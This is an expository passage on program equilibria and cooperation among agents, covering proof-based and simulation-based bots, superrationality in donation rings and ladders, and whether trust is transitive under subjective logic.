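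Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for statements P(k) that depend on a number k, such as "two FairBots with a limit of k characters cooperate". Suppose PA can prove, for every k, that P(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then PA can prove P(k) for every k above some threshold. Here f must grow sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of characters needed to write k. Two FairBots with the same limit therefore cooperate once that limit is high enough, although the theorem doesn't give the threshold. Critch extends the result to agents with different programs and different limits, provided they search further when their opponent's program is longer.

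An agent that searches for a proof about its opponent and finds none may have learned little about that opponent. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) stress in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that having no short proof of a statement is different from having a short proof of its opposite. Their computer-checked results include the case of CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, so its program is FairBot's with the two actions swapped.

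Suppose that FairBot and CupodBot have the same limit and that FairBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. Swapping the two actions throughout this proof gives an equally long proof that FairBot will defect. CupodBot would find that proof and defect, so FairBot's proof would be wrong, which is impossible. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof either and cooperates. Even with CupodBot's complete code, FairBot cannot prove that CupodBot will cooperate, however high their shared limit is.

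Limited search can also break a chain. In a constructed example, A, B and C are all FairBots, but C first runs a long calculation and defects if the result is odd. The result is even, but the shortest proof of this is 100 million characters long. A stops its proof search at 1 million characters, while B and C search up to 10 billion. We assume these limits are otherwise high enough for FairBots to cooperate.

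| Pair | What they can prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Each proves that the other will cooperate | Both cooperate |
| B and C | Each proves that the other will cooperate | Both cooperate |
| A and C | Neither proves that the other will cooperate | Both defect |

A few more lines would turn a proof that C cooperates with A into a proof that the result is even, so the proof that C cooperates must be almost 100 million characters long. A stops searching long before that and defects. C cannot prove that A will cooperate, because A won't, so C defects too. With the usual payoffs, both earn 0 when they could have earned 1. Unlike PrudentBot, A would cooperate if it had the proof.

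Even an agent with unlimited search may fail to predict another agent, because the two may accept different axioms. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of agents called WaitFairBot. One of them cooperates only if PA+1 is consistent and can prove that the opponent will cooperate. PA cannot prove that PA+1 is consistent, so it cannot prove that this WaitFairBot will cooperate with anyone. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, so it defects against this WaitFairBot. We can complete the chain with a version of FairBot that searches in PA+2, which adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent. The paper does not discuss this chain, but it follows from the definitions that this version achieves mutual cooperation with both FairBot and WaitFairBot.

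### Supplying the missing proof

In the example with the long calculation, B can restore the link by giving A the proof that the result is even. Finding a proof may require trying an enormous number of candidates, but checking one only requires confirming that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Critch notes that these checks mostly compare strings of characters, which takes time proportional to the strings' length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 characters, but a checker reads only the one it is given.

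If A has a rule for accepting proofs it has checked, it can start from the result being even and only has to find the short remainder of the argument. A doesn't need to trust B, because the check rejects faulty proofs and a proof's validity doesn't depend on who supplies it.

C must also be able to see that A has the proof, because C cooperates only if it can prove that A will, and A would defect without the proof. B therefore has to give A the proof before the programs read each other, or in a way that C can take into account. A must also accept the axioms that the proof uses. For example, an agent that accepts only PA will not accept a proof in PA+2 that WaitFairBot will cooperate.

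The proof must also be about the program that C runs. If A can read B's code but not C's, B could send a valid proof about some other program that does cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues study agents with only partial information about each other. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players defect.

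B may be able to assure A that C will cooperate but not prove it, in which case A has to trust B. Even a proof would not lead PrudentBot to cooperate with CooperateBot, because PrudentBot already has a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate and still defects.

### Simulation instead of proof

It may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but an agent can still run it and see what it does. However, if two agents each start by running the other, neither finishes. In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a simple solution, the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running the other agent. Otherwise, it runs the other agent and copies that agent's move.

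Suppose ε is 1% and two such agents meet. The first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Each agent in the chain has a 1% chance of cooperating outright, which ends the chain after 99 simulations on average. Every earlier agent in the chain then copies this cooperation, so both agents always cooperate. An opponent that always defects earns 1.5 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.015, whereas one that cooperates earns 1.

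A lower ε makes the agent harder to exploit but slower to reach a decision. Filan finds this wasteful compared with Löb's theorem, where the length of the proof doesn't depend on any such probability. Oesterheld largely agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could recognise the repetition and skip most of it. Oesterheld also says that proof-based agents and ε-grounded FairBots cooperate with each other, because a proof-based agent can prove that the simulating agent will copy its cooperation.

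### Simulating several agents at once

With three players, an agent may need to simulate both of the others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why simply extending the ε-grounded FairBot in this way doesn't work. If ε is 1%, each simulation starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. The process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing.

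Players can sometimes sustain cooperation by each simulating one of the others at random and copying its move. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that each player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. If one player always defects, each of the others defects about 98% of the time. The defector gains 1 but loses about 1.96 from the others' defections, so it ends up worse off. A ring in which each player simulates the next also sustains cooperation in this game.

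In other games, players need to know who defected first. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to everyone, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. Defecting gains a player 5, so player 1's penalty of 3 is not enough to deter it unless the other player also retaliates by defecting, which costs the original defector another 3. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or retaliating against player 3. In the chain, A has correctly predicted B's move without learning what C did to provoke it.

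Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling when the simulations stop. Each agent reads a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004, the count is 2. The agent first simulates everyone with the first two numbers removed from the list. Their count is 0, so they act without simulating anyone. Next, it simulates everyone with only the first number removed, which makes their count 1. Finally, it chooses its own move as if these simulations were the first two rounds of a repeated game. Each simulated agent has a lower count than the agent simulating it, so the process always ends.

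Player 1 can now see who defected first. With these agents, cooperation by all three players is an equilibrium when ε is below one-sixth, even if each agent has a private list of random numbers.

Some games require a shared list. In another of the paper's examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless they both hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. If all three read the same list, the other two see the same defection in their simulations and can both hire lawyers.

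Suppose instead that the lists are private and that pirate 1 defects 75% of the time. The other two each hire a lawyer 75% of the time, independently of each other and of whether pirate 1 defects. Both hire lawyers only 56% of the time, and pirate 1 earns 10.75 on average instead of 10. Responding to defection by defecting doesn't deter pirate 1 either. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no program in a broad class of simulation-based programs can sustain full cooperation among the pirates. The pirates may be able to predict one another, in the sense of knowing the exact odds of each move, but they cannot coordinate a punishment that requires two of them to act together.

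With a shared list, the agents can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than they could secure if the others tried to punish them. Oesterheld acknowledges to Filan that this requires more coordination than the original ε-grounded agents did. If the agents use different values of ε, their programs still finish, but the game no longer corresponds to a simple repeated game.

### One simulation that every agent watches

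Agents don't need to coordinate separate simulations if they all watch the same one. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that simulates two agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows both of them the result before they choose. With three agents, such a device would show A what C does, so A would not need to find out through B.

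If there is only one simulation, agents who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will respond to their choice, so they defect. Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation, which ends the process. Agents then cannot tell whether they are real or simulated, and only the real agents' moves affect the payoffs.

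Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in any of the simulations. An agent that is thinking of defecting has a 1% chance of being real and a 99% chance of being in a simulation. With the usual payoffs, it gains 0.5 by defecting if it is real. If it is in a simulation, the real agents will see the defection and both defect, so it loses 1. Defecting therefore loses 0.985 on average.

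Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to repeating the game indefinitely, so it allows the same unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could demand that the other let itself be exploited whenever the number of nested simulations is a multiple of ten, and threaten to defect if it refuses.

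## Cooperation in rings and open chains

An agent can gain from cooperating even if the agent it helps can never repay it. Suppose A can give to B, B to C, and C to A. For each gift, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. All three choose whether to give once and at the same time.

| Who gives | A ends up with | B ends up with | C ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
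| Only B and C | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Only A | −1 | 3 | 0 |

### Whom an agent predicts and who responds to it

A never receives anything from B. Giving lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever the others do, and only a gift from C can offset this. A therefore has a selfish reason to give only if C is more likely to give when A gives than when A doesn't. Since a gift from C is worth 3, the difference between the two probabilities must be more than one-third.

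Suppose agents A, B and C form a ring, and each gives if it predicts that the next one will give. A then has to predict B, B has to predict C, and C has to predict A.

| Agent | Gives to and predicts | Receives from and is predicted by |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C |
| B | C | A |
| C | A | B |

Under this policy, A decides whether to give by predicting B (A → B), but A's reason to give is that C can predict A (C → A). If C could not predict A, C could not respond to A's choice, and A would do better to keep.

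A gains nothing by checking on B. If A gave unconditionally, C would predict this and give to A, and A would still end up with 2. But B could then keep without losing A's gift, which would leave B with 3 and C with −1. A's check protects C by giving B a reason to give.

A must also know how C will respond. If A thought C would give in any case, or keep in any case, A would keep. So although A's policy requires only a forecast of B, A's reason for adopting it depends on what A knows about C.

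### A ring based on proofs

The agents can be programs like FairBot, which search for proofs about each other's source code. A gives if it can prove that B gives, B gives if it can prove that C gives, and C gives if it can prove that A gives. Otherwise they keep. Let a, b and c be the statements that A, B and C give, and let □ mean "Peano arithmetic can prove", as before. The argument for two FairBots extends to three agents:

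1. □b → a, □c → b and □a → c. Each of these follows from one agent's program.
2. □(a and b and c) → (□a and □b and □c), because a proof that all three give also proves that each does.
3. □(a and b and c) → (a and b and c), from steps 1 and 2.
4. a and b and c, by Löb's theorem.

All three agents find this proof and give. None of them can gain by switching to another program, because each receives a gift only if it provably gives.

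The proof uses all three programs, so it fails if A can read B's program but not C's. A then knows only that B gives if B can prove that C gives. For all A knows, C always keeps, in which case B would keep too. A therefore cannot prove that B gives, so A keeps. C then keeps because it cannot prove that A gives, and B keeps because it cannot prove that C gives. Each agent gets 0 instead of 2.

Because A cannot reason about C, it cannot predict B either. In Wolpert's ring, by contrast, each device can infer the next one but not the one after that. The two cases differ because A has to predict B from B's program, and what that program does depends on C.

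A does not need to know everything about C. It would be enough for A to accept that C gives if C can prove that A gives, provided that C can tell that A accepts this. B could tell A that C behaves this way, but A would have to trust B unless A knew which program C runs.

### A ring based on simulation

The agents can also run each other's programs, as ε-grounded FairBots do. Each gives outright with probability ε and otherwise runs the next agent's program and copies the result. A runs B, which runs C, which runs A, and so on until one of them gives outright, so all three always give.

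As with two agents, this takes about 1/ε simulations on average. The number does not depend on the size of the ring, because each program starts at most one other. This also avoids the runaway growth that Cooper and colleagues describe for programs that each run two others.

An agent that always keeps now receives a gift only when its predecessor gives outright. If A always keeps, it averages 3ε, or 0.03 if ε is 1%, instead of the 2 it would get by giving, so giving is better as long as ε is below two-thirds. This also holds in longer rings, because the agent that could give to A runs A's program directly.

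A must be able to execute C's code but does not have to understand it, as it would in the proof-based ring. If C answered requests from a remote server, A could run B without seeing C's code, but A would have to trust that the server runs the same program that will make C's real choice. If A has no access to C at all, its simulation of B stops when B calls C.

One agent that always keeps can still greatly reduce giving throughout the ring. The agent before it gives only 1% of the time, and the one before that 1.99%. In a very long ring the effect weakens with distance, because a simulation that starts far away will probably reach an agent that gives outright before it reaches the one that always keeps. An agent 69 places before the one that always keeps gives half the time.

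### Open chains

The chain of predictions is open if C can still give to A but cannot predict A. C's program must decide without checking on anyone. With these programs, everyone gives if C always gives, because B can prove that C gives and A can prove that B gives, but nobody gives if C always keeps. The agents do not need Löb's theorem, and a simulation ends after two steps without any program having to give outright to stop it.

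C has a reason to give because B responds to C, and B has a reason because A responds to B. Nobody responds to A, so A does better to keep, whatever B does. B then gains nothing by giving, so B keeps too, and C no longer has a reason to give. If the agents choose their programs selfishly and foresee this, nobody gives, even though A → B and B → C still hold.

### Donation circles and ladders

C's choice may be linked to A's even if C cannot predict A. If the two reason alike, A can treat its own choice as evidence about C's. Meulemans and colleagues' identical agents cooperated for this reason. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called the idea superrationality in 1983. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld applies it to agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never interact, and asks whom they should help.

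One of Oesterheld's examples is a donation circle of six participants who cannot communicate but know that they reason in similar ways. Each can either raise the next participant's payoff by $5 or raise their own by $2. If all give, each gets $5 instead of $2. In a repeated version, they could sustain giving by all playing tit-for-tat, but a participant's choice would influence the previous participant only through the four others, and the influence would be lost if any of them did not pass it on. With correlated choices, neither repetition nor the length of the circle matters. Each participant only needs a strong enough correlation with the one who can give to them.

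Oesterheld also calculates how strong the correlation has to be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the same calculation applies to the ring. If A expects C to match its choice 80% of the time, A earns 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 on average by giving and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 by keeping. Giving is better if their choices match more than two-thirds of the time.

In a donation ladder, participants stand in a long line and each can give only to the person behind them, so the first receives nothing and the last cannot give. Participants don't know their place in the line, but each probably has someone in front who faces the same decision and will probably make the same choice. Giving is therefore evidence of a gain of about $5, while keeping earns $2. No participant can influence the one who gives to them, so ordinary reciprocity could not work even if the game were repeated.

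Oesterheld concludes that superrational agents should also help those who can never help them in return. For example, an advanced civilisation that meets a much weaker one has a reason not to destroy it, because a still more powerful civilisation may be making a similar decision about the first. Oesterheld thinks superrational agents can safely leave out only those that do not cooperate superrationally themselves. If an agent adopted a stricter rule, that would be evidence that other agents were adopting rules that excluded it.

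Cooperation can break down if the participants learn their places. The first participant has nobody in front and so keeps. The second realises this and keeps too, and the same reasoning continues down the line. Participant 42 keeps only because the 41 participants in front will keep. This resembles the open chain, in which A had no reason to give and the others' reasons depended on A's. Participants could avoid the problem by committing to give before they learn their places. Oesterheld suggests that those far down the line might also do better not to think about the first participant.

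More generally, the more an agent already knows about the others, the less it learns about them from its own choice. If A has read C's program and found that C always gives, A's choice is no longer evidence about C's, and A does better to keep. Being able to predict C can thus remove A's reason to give. Oesterheld thinks that superrationality matters little between people on Earth because they usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices.

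### When A resembles B and B resembles C

Similarity may not be transitive. In a constructed example, A and C are each equally likely to give or keep, and their choices are independent. B makes the same choice as A and C when they agree, and is equally likely to match either when they differ. B therefore matches each of them 75% of the time, but A and C match each other only half the time.

| Agent | Receives from | Average payoff if it gives | Average payoff if it keeps |
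|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | A | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| C | B | 1.25 | 0.75 |

B and C have a reason to give, but A does not. A's choice is evidence about B's, but B never gives to A. If B works out that A will keep, B's choice is no longer evidence about A's, so B keeps as well, and then so does C.

In a ring of three, each pair includes an agent that can give to the other, so if two agents do not resemble each other, one of them has no reason to give. In longer rings, only neighbours have to be similar. When A resembles B and B resembles C, A is guaranteed to resemble C only if both resemblances are strong enough. For example, if A and B match more than five-sixths of the time, and so do B and C, then A and C must match more than two-thirds of the time, which is enough for A to give.

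An agent also has to consider its similarity to the neighbour it receives from. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies games in which two players receive a signal of how different they are. A typical policy is to cooperate only if the difference is at or below some threshold. Suppose A and B differ by 1, B and C by 1, and A and C by 2. If each agent gives to the next only when they differ by at most 1, A and B give but C keeps. A gets −1, B gets 2 and C gets 3. A should have considered its similarity to C, from whom it receives, instead of to B.

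In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) assign a separate similarity value to each pair of agents. Agent A's value for agent C is A's estimate of the probability that C would make the same switch if A switched strategy. A combination of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by switching, given the probability that others would switch with it.

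The paper's definition covers symmetric games, but we can extend it to the ring. If everyone is giving, A would save 1 by switching to keeping but lose 3 if C switched too. Everyone giving is therefore an equilibrium if A's value for C, B's value for A and C's value for B are all at least one-third. A's value for B makes no difference. In symmetric games, by contrast, an agent may depend on everyone at once. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an equilibrium can fall short of the best strategy everyone could share. This limit depends on the product of an agent's values for all the others, so a single value of zero removes the guarantee.

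Kundu and colleagues also told nine language models how similar they were to their opponent before a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players. Of five models tested further, two cooperated in response to high similarity scores even when the scores supposedly came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which give no evidence of similarity. In a ring, such a model might give because of a resemblance to its benefactor that does not exist.

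### Treutlein's model of correlated choices

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes correlated choices as a joint belief about what all the agents will do. This belief is a dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, if every action that is possible under it has the highest expected payoff for the agent taking it, given what that action implies about what the other agents will do.

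Suppose each agent in the ring assigns a 99% probability to all three giving and a 1% probability to all three keeping. An agent then expects 2 if it gives and 0 if it keeps. These expectations stay the same however small the second probability becomes, so everyone giving is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein proves that any definite choice of actions is a dependency equilibrium if it leaves every agent at least as well off as in some ordinary Nash equilibrium.

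Treutlein acknowledges that the concept therefore rules out little. It also assumes that all the agents share the same belief, which Treutlein considers too strong unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation leads them to share it. The result shows that all three agents would have a reason to give if they held a certain belief, but their actual similarity may not justify that belief, and does not in the example where A and C choose independently.

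Treutlein also considers a direct model of similarity, in which cooperators use the same or an equivalent decision procedure and everyone else's choices are independent of theirs. Partial similarity in this model means only that an agent is unsure whether another is a cooperator. Actual similarity among cooperators is therefore transitive, so the model cannot represent an agent B that resembles both A and C for different reasons. Treutlein notes that an agent may be more confident that others are cooperators if they share its values. Oesterheld leaves open how far superrational agents would form clusters based on the strength of their correlations. Such clusters could overlap if similarity is not transitive.

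### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists reject this reasoning because A's choice has no effect on C's. They compare the correlation between the two choices to one produced by a gene that causes both a taste for liquorice and an illness. People who eat liquorice would be more likely to fall ill, but giving it up would not protect anyone.

One answer is that people who notice their taste for liquorice already have the bad news about their health, so they learn nothing more about it by deciding not to eat liquorice. A's evidence about C is different if it comes from the decision itself, because when two agents follow the same reasoning, neither knows what it will conclude until it has finished reasoning.

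Oesterheld's reply uses exact copies. In one version of Hofstadter's game, each of 20 participants can raise everyone else's payoff by $2 or raise their own by $5. Taking the $5 is better for each participant whatever the others do. But if the participants are exact copies in identical circumstances, they will all make the same choice, so each will get $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. Oesterheld also argues that, in some problems of this kind, a causal decision theorist would choose to become an agent that takes such correlations into account. For example, a programmer who is about to put three copies of one program into the ring causes all three choices by writing it, so even on causal grounds the programmer should make it give.

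This reply is strongest for exact copies, whose similarity is always transitive. It is weaker for agents that happen to reason alike, because no single decision causes all their choices. Kundu and colleagues doubt that their work can settle which theory is right. In their tests, one model, GPT 5.4 mini, tended to treat its opponent's choice as independent and defected even when told the two were 100% similar.

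### Indirect reciprocity in repeated rings

If the ring repeats, agents can respond to what they observe and don't need to read programs or draw conclusions from their own choices. Suppose each agent gives in the first round and then gives exactly when it received something in the previous round. If A keeps once, B keeps in the next round and C in the round after that, so A loses 3 two rounds after saving 1. In a ring of n agents, the loss takes n − 1 rounds to reach A. If each round is followed by another with probability δ, giving is worthwhile when 3 × δⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1.

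| Agents in the ring | Lowest δ at which giving is worthwhile | Chance that all the others follow the rule, if 90% of the population do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 90% |
| 3 | 58% | 81% |
| 5 | 76% | 66% |
| 10 | 89% | 39% |
| 30 | 96% | 5% |

The response is faster if each agent instead gives when the next one gave in the previous round. C then reacts to A directly, and a δ of one-third is enough for a ring of any size. But C has to observe whether A gave to B. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, developed a more general theory in which individuals help those who have helped others. The theory doesn't require a ring or repeated meetings between the same two individuals.

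Under either rule, a single agent that never gives eventually stops everyone else from giving. In 1989, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled whether reciprocity in rings could evolve and found that the conditions for this become more restrictive as the group grows. The last column of the table illustrates one reason. Even if 90% of a population follow the rule and rings form at random, an agent in a ring of 30 has only about a 5% chance that all its partners follow it too.

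## Trust that passes through an intermediary

An agent A that cannot predict C may still copy an agent B that can. If A trusts B and B relies on C, A could rely on C too, as people do when they hire a friend's plumber. Trust is not transitive, because this step does not always work. B's reliance can still be evidence that C is reliable, so A has to judge how good that evidence is and how much is at stake.

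### How sure A needs to be

Suppose A can cooperate with C or leave C alone. A gains 2 if C reciprocates, loses 4 if C does not, and gets 0 by leaving C alone. If C reciprocates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4 on average. A should therefore cooperate only if C is at least two-thirds likely to reciprocate.

Now suppose A's forecast of C comes through a chain in which each link is right 80% of the time. The earlier figures for the accumulation of errors give these average gains when the forecast is favourable and A acts on it:

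| Links between A and C | A's average gain if errors are independent | A's average gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.40 |
| 3 | −0.35 | −1.60 |

With two independent links, the forecast is right 68% of the time, just above the two-thirds A needs. With three, it is right only 60.8% of the time, so A should stay away. If A does not know whether the errors are independent, two links guarantee only 60% accuracy, which is also too low. Each of the two links would have to be right five-sixths of the time to guarantee two-thirds.

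These figures assume that half of all potential partners reciprocate. If only 300 out of 1,000 do, a forecast that is right 68% of the time about both kinds of partner is favourable for 204 of them, but also for 224 of the 700 who will not reciprocate. A partner with a favourable forecast then reciprocates only 48% of the time, and A loses more than 1 on average by cooperating.

### The case against transitive trust

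The best-known objection comes from computer security. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) object to any account of trust that lets B add to the list of those A trusts without A's consent or even knowledge. A could then no longer limit its own risks. Suppose A trusts B but considers R a thief. If trust were transitive and B came to trust R, A would trust R too.

Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, gives an example from cryptography. To send someone a secure message, a user needs that person's public key and has to be sure it is the right one. In a common arrangement, the authorities that vouch for keys form a tree. A user who wants the key of someone on another branch has to trust their own authority, the authority above it and the authority on the other branch. Users may need keys from anywhere in the tree, so they have to trust all of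 it.

A recommendation can also mislead when nobody has lied. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob gets excellent service at Carol's garage and recommends it to Alice. But Carol treats Bob so well because she wants to date him, and Alice gets a worse deal.

Christianson also examines a tempting but flawed proof that trust is transitive. Here, A trusts B about a claim if A would believe the claim on hearing it from B. Suppose C tells A something. A reasons that B, who trusts C, would believe it if B knew what C had said. A considers B competent, so A concludes that it must be true. One sign of the flaw is that the argument never uses the assumption that B is honest.

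Trusting C because B does can be a mistake, since C's words may mean one thing to A and another to B. Suppose C holds the backup copy of B's secret key, and C's computer is about to shut down for good while B is offline. C can broadcast the key so that B does not lose it, or destroy it so that nobody else gets it. Only B and C know which B would prefer. C asks A to tell B that the key is a certain string of digits. B knows that this message means C has destroyed the key, but A takes it literally. B was right to trust C and told A nothing false, yet A now wrongly believes that the digits are the key.

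Relying on someone, by contrast, is transitive. If A relies on B to issue a safety certificate and B relies on C to run the tests, A also relies on C, perhaps without knowing it. But A doesn't have to trust either of them if the tests are public and A can repeat them.

Christianson concludes that designers should limit how much trust a system requires. This is difficult because people may not want to reveal whom they distrust, but they can agree on a precaution without agreeing on the reason for it. For example, a bank may require two managers with different keys to open its safe. This stops a dishonest manager from emptying the safe alone, and makes it less useful for robbers to take one manager's family hostage. The bank never has to say whether it trusts its managers. Christianson compares this kind of design to diplomacy. However, a precaution against an imaginary threat can create a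 real one. In one example, Alice wrongly fears that Carol will reveal a secret key they share, so she insists on using a key escrow service, which holds keys for others. An intelligence agency has already broken into the service.

### When B's trust is a reason for A to trust C

These examples show that A's trust in C does not follow from A's trust in B and B's trust in C. Alfano argues in *The Topology of Communities of Trust* that B's trust in C still gives A a reason to trust C, though other considerations can outweigh it. People who are good at something tend to be better than average at judging who else is good at it. And if B wishes A well and has good sense, B will not knowingly send A to someone who is likely to betray A.

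The two positions are compatible, because Christianson rejects a rule that would extend A's trust automatically, while Alfano describes evidence that A can examine and reject. Alice had a good reason to try Carol's garage, but that reason would have been much weaker if she had known how Carol felt about Bob.

Science could not function without reasons of this sort. A biologist who uses a result from statistics usually cannot check the proof, and nobody has time to read every study that a paper cites, let alone repeat the experiments. Alfano cites the philosopher John Hardwig's view that much of our knowledge rests on the trustworthiness of other members of a research community. Chains of trust work better here than at the garage because every reader sees the same published result and any of them may find a mistake in it. They work badly when authors repeat a claim without checking it, because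 ten papers that rely on the same experiment provide no more evidence than the experiment itself.

A also has to distinguish B's conduct from B's judgement. Suppose B keeps its own promises 95% of the time but is right only 60% of the time about whether others will keep theirs. With the payoffs above, A gains 1.7 on average by cooperating with B, but loses 0.4 by cooperating with someone B recommends. For A to trust C through B, Alfano therefore requires that A trust B, that B trust C, and that A trust B's judgement about who is trustworthy in the matter at hand. One test is whether A would go on trusting C after getting to know C directly. Someone who learns that a friend passes their secrets on to an untrustworthy sibling will probably stop confiding in the friend.

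Even if B has good judgement, B may have learned the wrong thing about C. The blog post *The transitivity of trust* observes that people who see a 1% risk of a friend revealing a secret worry considerably more about that friend's friend than the 1.99% implied by two independent 1% risks. Its preferred explanation is that friends behave well towards each other partly because they expect to keep dealing with each other. C has that incentive with B but not with A. B has mostly seen how C treats B, so B may predict that perfectly and still mislead A about how C will treat A.

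### Subjective logic

Computer scientists have tried to calculate how much trust remains after it passes through a chain of intermediaries. Subjective logic, a leading system developed by Audun Jøsang, distinguishes functional trust, which concerns how well someone does a task, from referral trust, which concerns how well they recommend others. In a valid chain, the last link is functional trust and all the earlier links are referral trust.

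An opinion in subjective logic has three parts, belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After p favourable and n unfavourable observations, they are:

belief = p ÷ (p + n + 2), disbelief = n ÷ (p + n + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (p + n + 2)

If B has seen C reciprocate seven times and fail once, B's belief is 0.7, its disbelief is 0.1 and its uncertainty is 0.2. To get a probability, we multiply the uncertainty by a base rate, which is the probability before any evidence, and add the result to the belief. With a base rate of 50%, B considers C 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 80% likely to reciprocate.

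A then discounts B's opinion according to how far A trusts B's recommendations. In the version that Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller (2015) use in *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources*, A multiplies B's belief and disbelief by the probability that B is trustworthy, and counts everything else as uncertainty. If seven of B's past recommendations to A were good and one was bad, that probability is also 80%, and A's opinion of C becomes:

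- belief: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- disbelief: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- uncertainty: 1 − 0.56 − 0.08 = 0.36

A therefore estimates a probability of 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 74% that C will reciprocate, and should cooperate. This is more than the 68% for two independent links because that calculation assumed that a failed link gives the opposite of the right answer. In subjective logic, A instead replaces B's advice with the base rate to the extent that A distrusts B. The base rate can therefore determine whether A should cooperate. If it were 25% for C, A's estimate would be 65%, just too low for A to cooperate, while B's would still be 75%.

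*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone, 2014) criticises an earlier version of the rule, in which A multiplies by its belief in B instead of by the probability. The objection is that B's evidence can almost disappear from the result. For example, if A has seen seven good recommendations from B and no bad ones, A's opinion of C can never rest on more than the equivalent of seven observations, even if B has observed C a million times. This limit has some merit, though, because if A doubts B's honesty, a bigger number from B does not remove the doubt.

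Their second objection is harder to answer. On Monday and again on Tuesday, Bob tests whether chocolate has medicinal qualities, and he tells Alice both sets of results. Alice can discount each report and then combine them, or combine the reports and then discount the total. The order should make no difference, but in their example the first method leaves Alice with an uncertainty of 0.345 and the second with 0.449. The first method counts her evidence about Bob twice, so she becomes too confident.

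Subjective logic avoids double counting by requiring that each link appear only once in the calculation. Škorić and colleagues point out that some networks, including ones with loops, can't meet this requirement unless the analyst discards some of the links. They propose scaling the evidence, so that if A gives B's evidence a weight of one half, B's seven favourable observations and one unfavourable one count as 3.5 and 0.5. The order of combining and discounting then doesn't affect the result.

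A better rule may not solve the whole problem. *A Difficulty in Trust Modelling* proves that, under some plausible conditions on uncertainty, no model that both combines evidence and passes trust along chains can consistently represent anyone's beliefs, except in the trivial case where nobody learns anything. One condition is that an extra report never increases uncertainty. This may not always hold, because enough conflicting reports can leave a listener knowing as little as at the start. The paper also constructs a network in which a tiny error in one opinion completely changes the final result, although it considers such networks unlikely in practice and expects some models to be good enough. Choosing among these models is difficult because there is no benchmark for testing discounting rules, as Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge. The 74% above is therefore only a rough guide, and A should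 be wary of a decision that depends on the difference between 65% and 68%.

### Four ways to bridge the gap

A and B can also change the situation so that A needs to know less about C, and C can make itself easier to predict.

| Arrangement | What it demands | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| B reports a forecast of C, and A scores it | A finds out what C did, and B cares about the score | B gains more by persuading A than by being right |
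| B guarantees C's conduct at its own cost | B can pay, and A and B can tell whether C has defaulted | B refuses to pay, or profits when C defaults |
| B deals with A and C separately | Whatever A and C exchange can pass through B | B exploits its position, or C's failure brings B down |
| C adopts a simpler policy | C wants A to predict it and gives up some flexibility | C changes its policy later, or A exploits it |

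Scoring works only if honesty gives B the best score it can expect. One rule with this property charges B the square of the difference between its forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if C reciprocated and 0 if it did not. If B thinks C is 60% likely to reciprocate, it pays 0.24 on average for saying so and 0.33 for saying 90%. Exaggerating costs B 0.09, so C can make it worthwhile with a bribe of 0.10. A could raise the charges, but B can avoid them by saying 50%. A then stays away from C and cannot score the forecast, because nobody finds out whether C would have reciprocated. A cautious B may therefore warn A against everyone. A can check this only by sometimes ignoring the warnings, at the risk of losing 4.

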